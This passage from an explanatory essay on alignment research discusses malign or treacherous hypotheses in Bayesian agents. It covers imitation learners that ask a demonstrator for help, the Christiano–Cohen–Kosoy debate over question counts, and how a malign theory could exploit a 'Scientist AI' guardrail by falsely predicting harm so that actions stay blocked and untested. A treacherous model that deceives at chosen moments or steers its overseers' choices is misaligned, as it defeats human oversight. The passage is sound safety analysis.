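Any method thorough enough to guarantee success has a more basic problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents whose expected reward eventually approaches the best available in every computable world. If the real world offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, then for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

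Roughly, the agent can't permanently stop testing an action, because some computable world matches everything it has seen so far and gives nearly maximal rewards after that action, and the agent has to try the action to succeed in that world. An agent with this guarantee would eventually expose any false report about A, but it would test the dangerous actions for the same reason.

Much work on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead describe an agent called Mentee. Like BoMAI, it leaves exploration to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. When they tested it in a simple world with irreversible mistakes, it beat both its weak mentor and the agents designed to try everything.

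### Asking for help when models disagree

An agent could also stop and ask whenever its leading models disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for an agent that has no reward to maximise and imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The agent's models predict what the demonstrator would do.

At each timestep, the imitator goes through these steps:

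1. It ranks the demonstrator models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps each model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives to the demonstrator's choosing it.
4. It takes each action with that probability. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

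Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the demonstrator choosing M1, M2 and M3, while another assigns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The lowest probabilities for the three actions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, so the imitator asks for help 10 per cent of the time. If a malign model predicts that the demonstrator would certainly choose C, no action has a positive probability under every model, so the imitator asks for help. The demonstrator then takes M2, which refutes the malign model.

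The true model is always among the leading ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. If θ is the probability of asking at a given timestep and |𝒜| is the number of actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|𝒜| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The imitator therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop. If the true model stays among the leading ones, the imitator's behaviour also converges to the demonstrator's. And if the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, an event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator, though this guarantee improves only slowly as the event becomes rarer.

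Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The simulation has 3¹² (about half a million) possible demonstrator models and sets α to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 timesteps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. Clients make requests in about three-eighths of the timesteps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of requests. The bound is far looser, since with equal priors it limits the sum of θ³ only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

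This method removes the opportunity that the malign model exploits. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online discussion of the algorithm, Michael Cohen (2021) assumed that each treacherous model would err only once. He contrasted this with reinforcement learning, where models "can err repeatedly on off-policy predictions". An imitator's models predict what the demonstrator would do next, and asking the demonstrator reveals whether they are right. A reinforcement learner's models disagree about action A, but a mentor who is asked to act will only take M1, M2 or M3 again. Somebody would have to take A to settle the disagreement.

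However, the imitator does not search for better actions than the demonstrator's. It copies the demonstrator's mixture of actions, so it averages 0.5, less than the 0.65 that BoMAI earns under the malign model's influence.

#### How many questions

Paul Christiano objected that the number of questions could be enormous. His example, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, has N equally weighted models of a person, one of them right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad models agree on the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad model dissents and claims that the correct action would be catastrophic. The agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w.

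Cohen thought that real data would quickly eliminate most bad models, since at least half of those ranked above the true model would probably fail to predict even one paragraph of text. After that, what matters is how the surviving treacherous models compare with the true one. He also pointed out that one question can stop a single malign model with n times the true model's weight. The agent needs many questions only if many such models err at different times. He expected many to choose the same especially valuable moments, which would reduce the number of questions. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when so many others were acting, because the disagreement would make the agent ask.

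Kosoy sketched a method that separates the two quantities. Suppose the person chooses between 0 and 1, all the models are deterministic, the true model's prior is at least δ, and the malign models' combined prior is at most ε. The agent discards every model with a prior below δ. It then outputs an answer only if the models that support that answer outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no remaining model disagrees. Otherwise it asks the person.

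Early on, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one model with weight at least δ. The total number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 1 per cent and δ is one in a million, that is about 10,000, nearly all from the second term.

Christiano agreed that this settled the deterministic case. If people behave randomly, he expected it to take something like (ε/δ)² questions, which would be 100 million here. He worried mainly about the size of the ratio. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended one took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 10³⁰. In the algorithm of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, α would then have to be smaller than 10⁻³⁰ to keep the true model in the leading set, and the factor α⁻³ in the bound would exceed 10⁹⁰. Cohen's best guess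 was still that the intended model would be shorter.

The central difficulty with asking for help seems to be that it works well if malign models are rare but becomes unusable if they hold most of the posterior probability. Christiano added two practical concerns, that efficient learning algorithms may run only one hypothesis at a time, as neural networks seem to, and that many systems might stop to ask for help at once.

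### Predictors that do not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed separating prediction from action. Their "Scientist AI" would look for theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities averaged over those theories, as a Bayes mixture does. It would not pursue goals or choose actions, but it could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

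A predictor of this kind still has to predict the results of actions that nobody has tried, and the data do not show which of those predictions are correct. Its prior and training therefore need to give little weight to theories that are accurate about everything tested but wrong about the rest.

How much a planning rule relies on one model depends on the direction of that model's error. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. If the truthful theory assigns action C a 50 per cent chance of harm and a malign theory assigns it none, the guardrail allows C only if the truthful theory has at most 2 per cent of the weight. This is good protection against hidden dangers. But if the malign theory assigns action A a 100 per cent chance of harm, it needs only slightly more than 1 per cent of the weight to block A. The agent then never takes A, so the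 malign theory's prediction is never tested and the theory keeps its weight.

If C meets the guardrail's safety standard, a malign theory could block A and B and leave C as the best permitted action. If there were no separate agent and people chose by comparing the predictor's answers about A, B and C, the theory could steer them in the same way unless somebody tested A.
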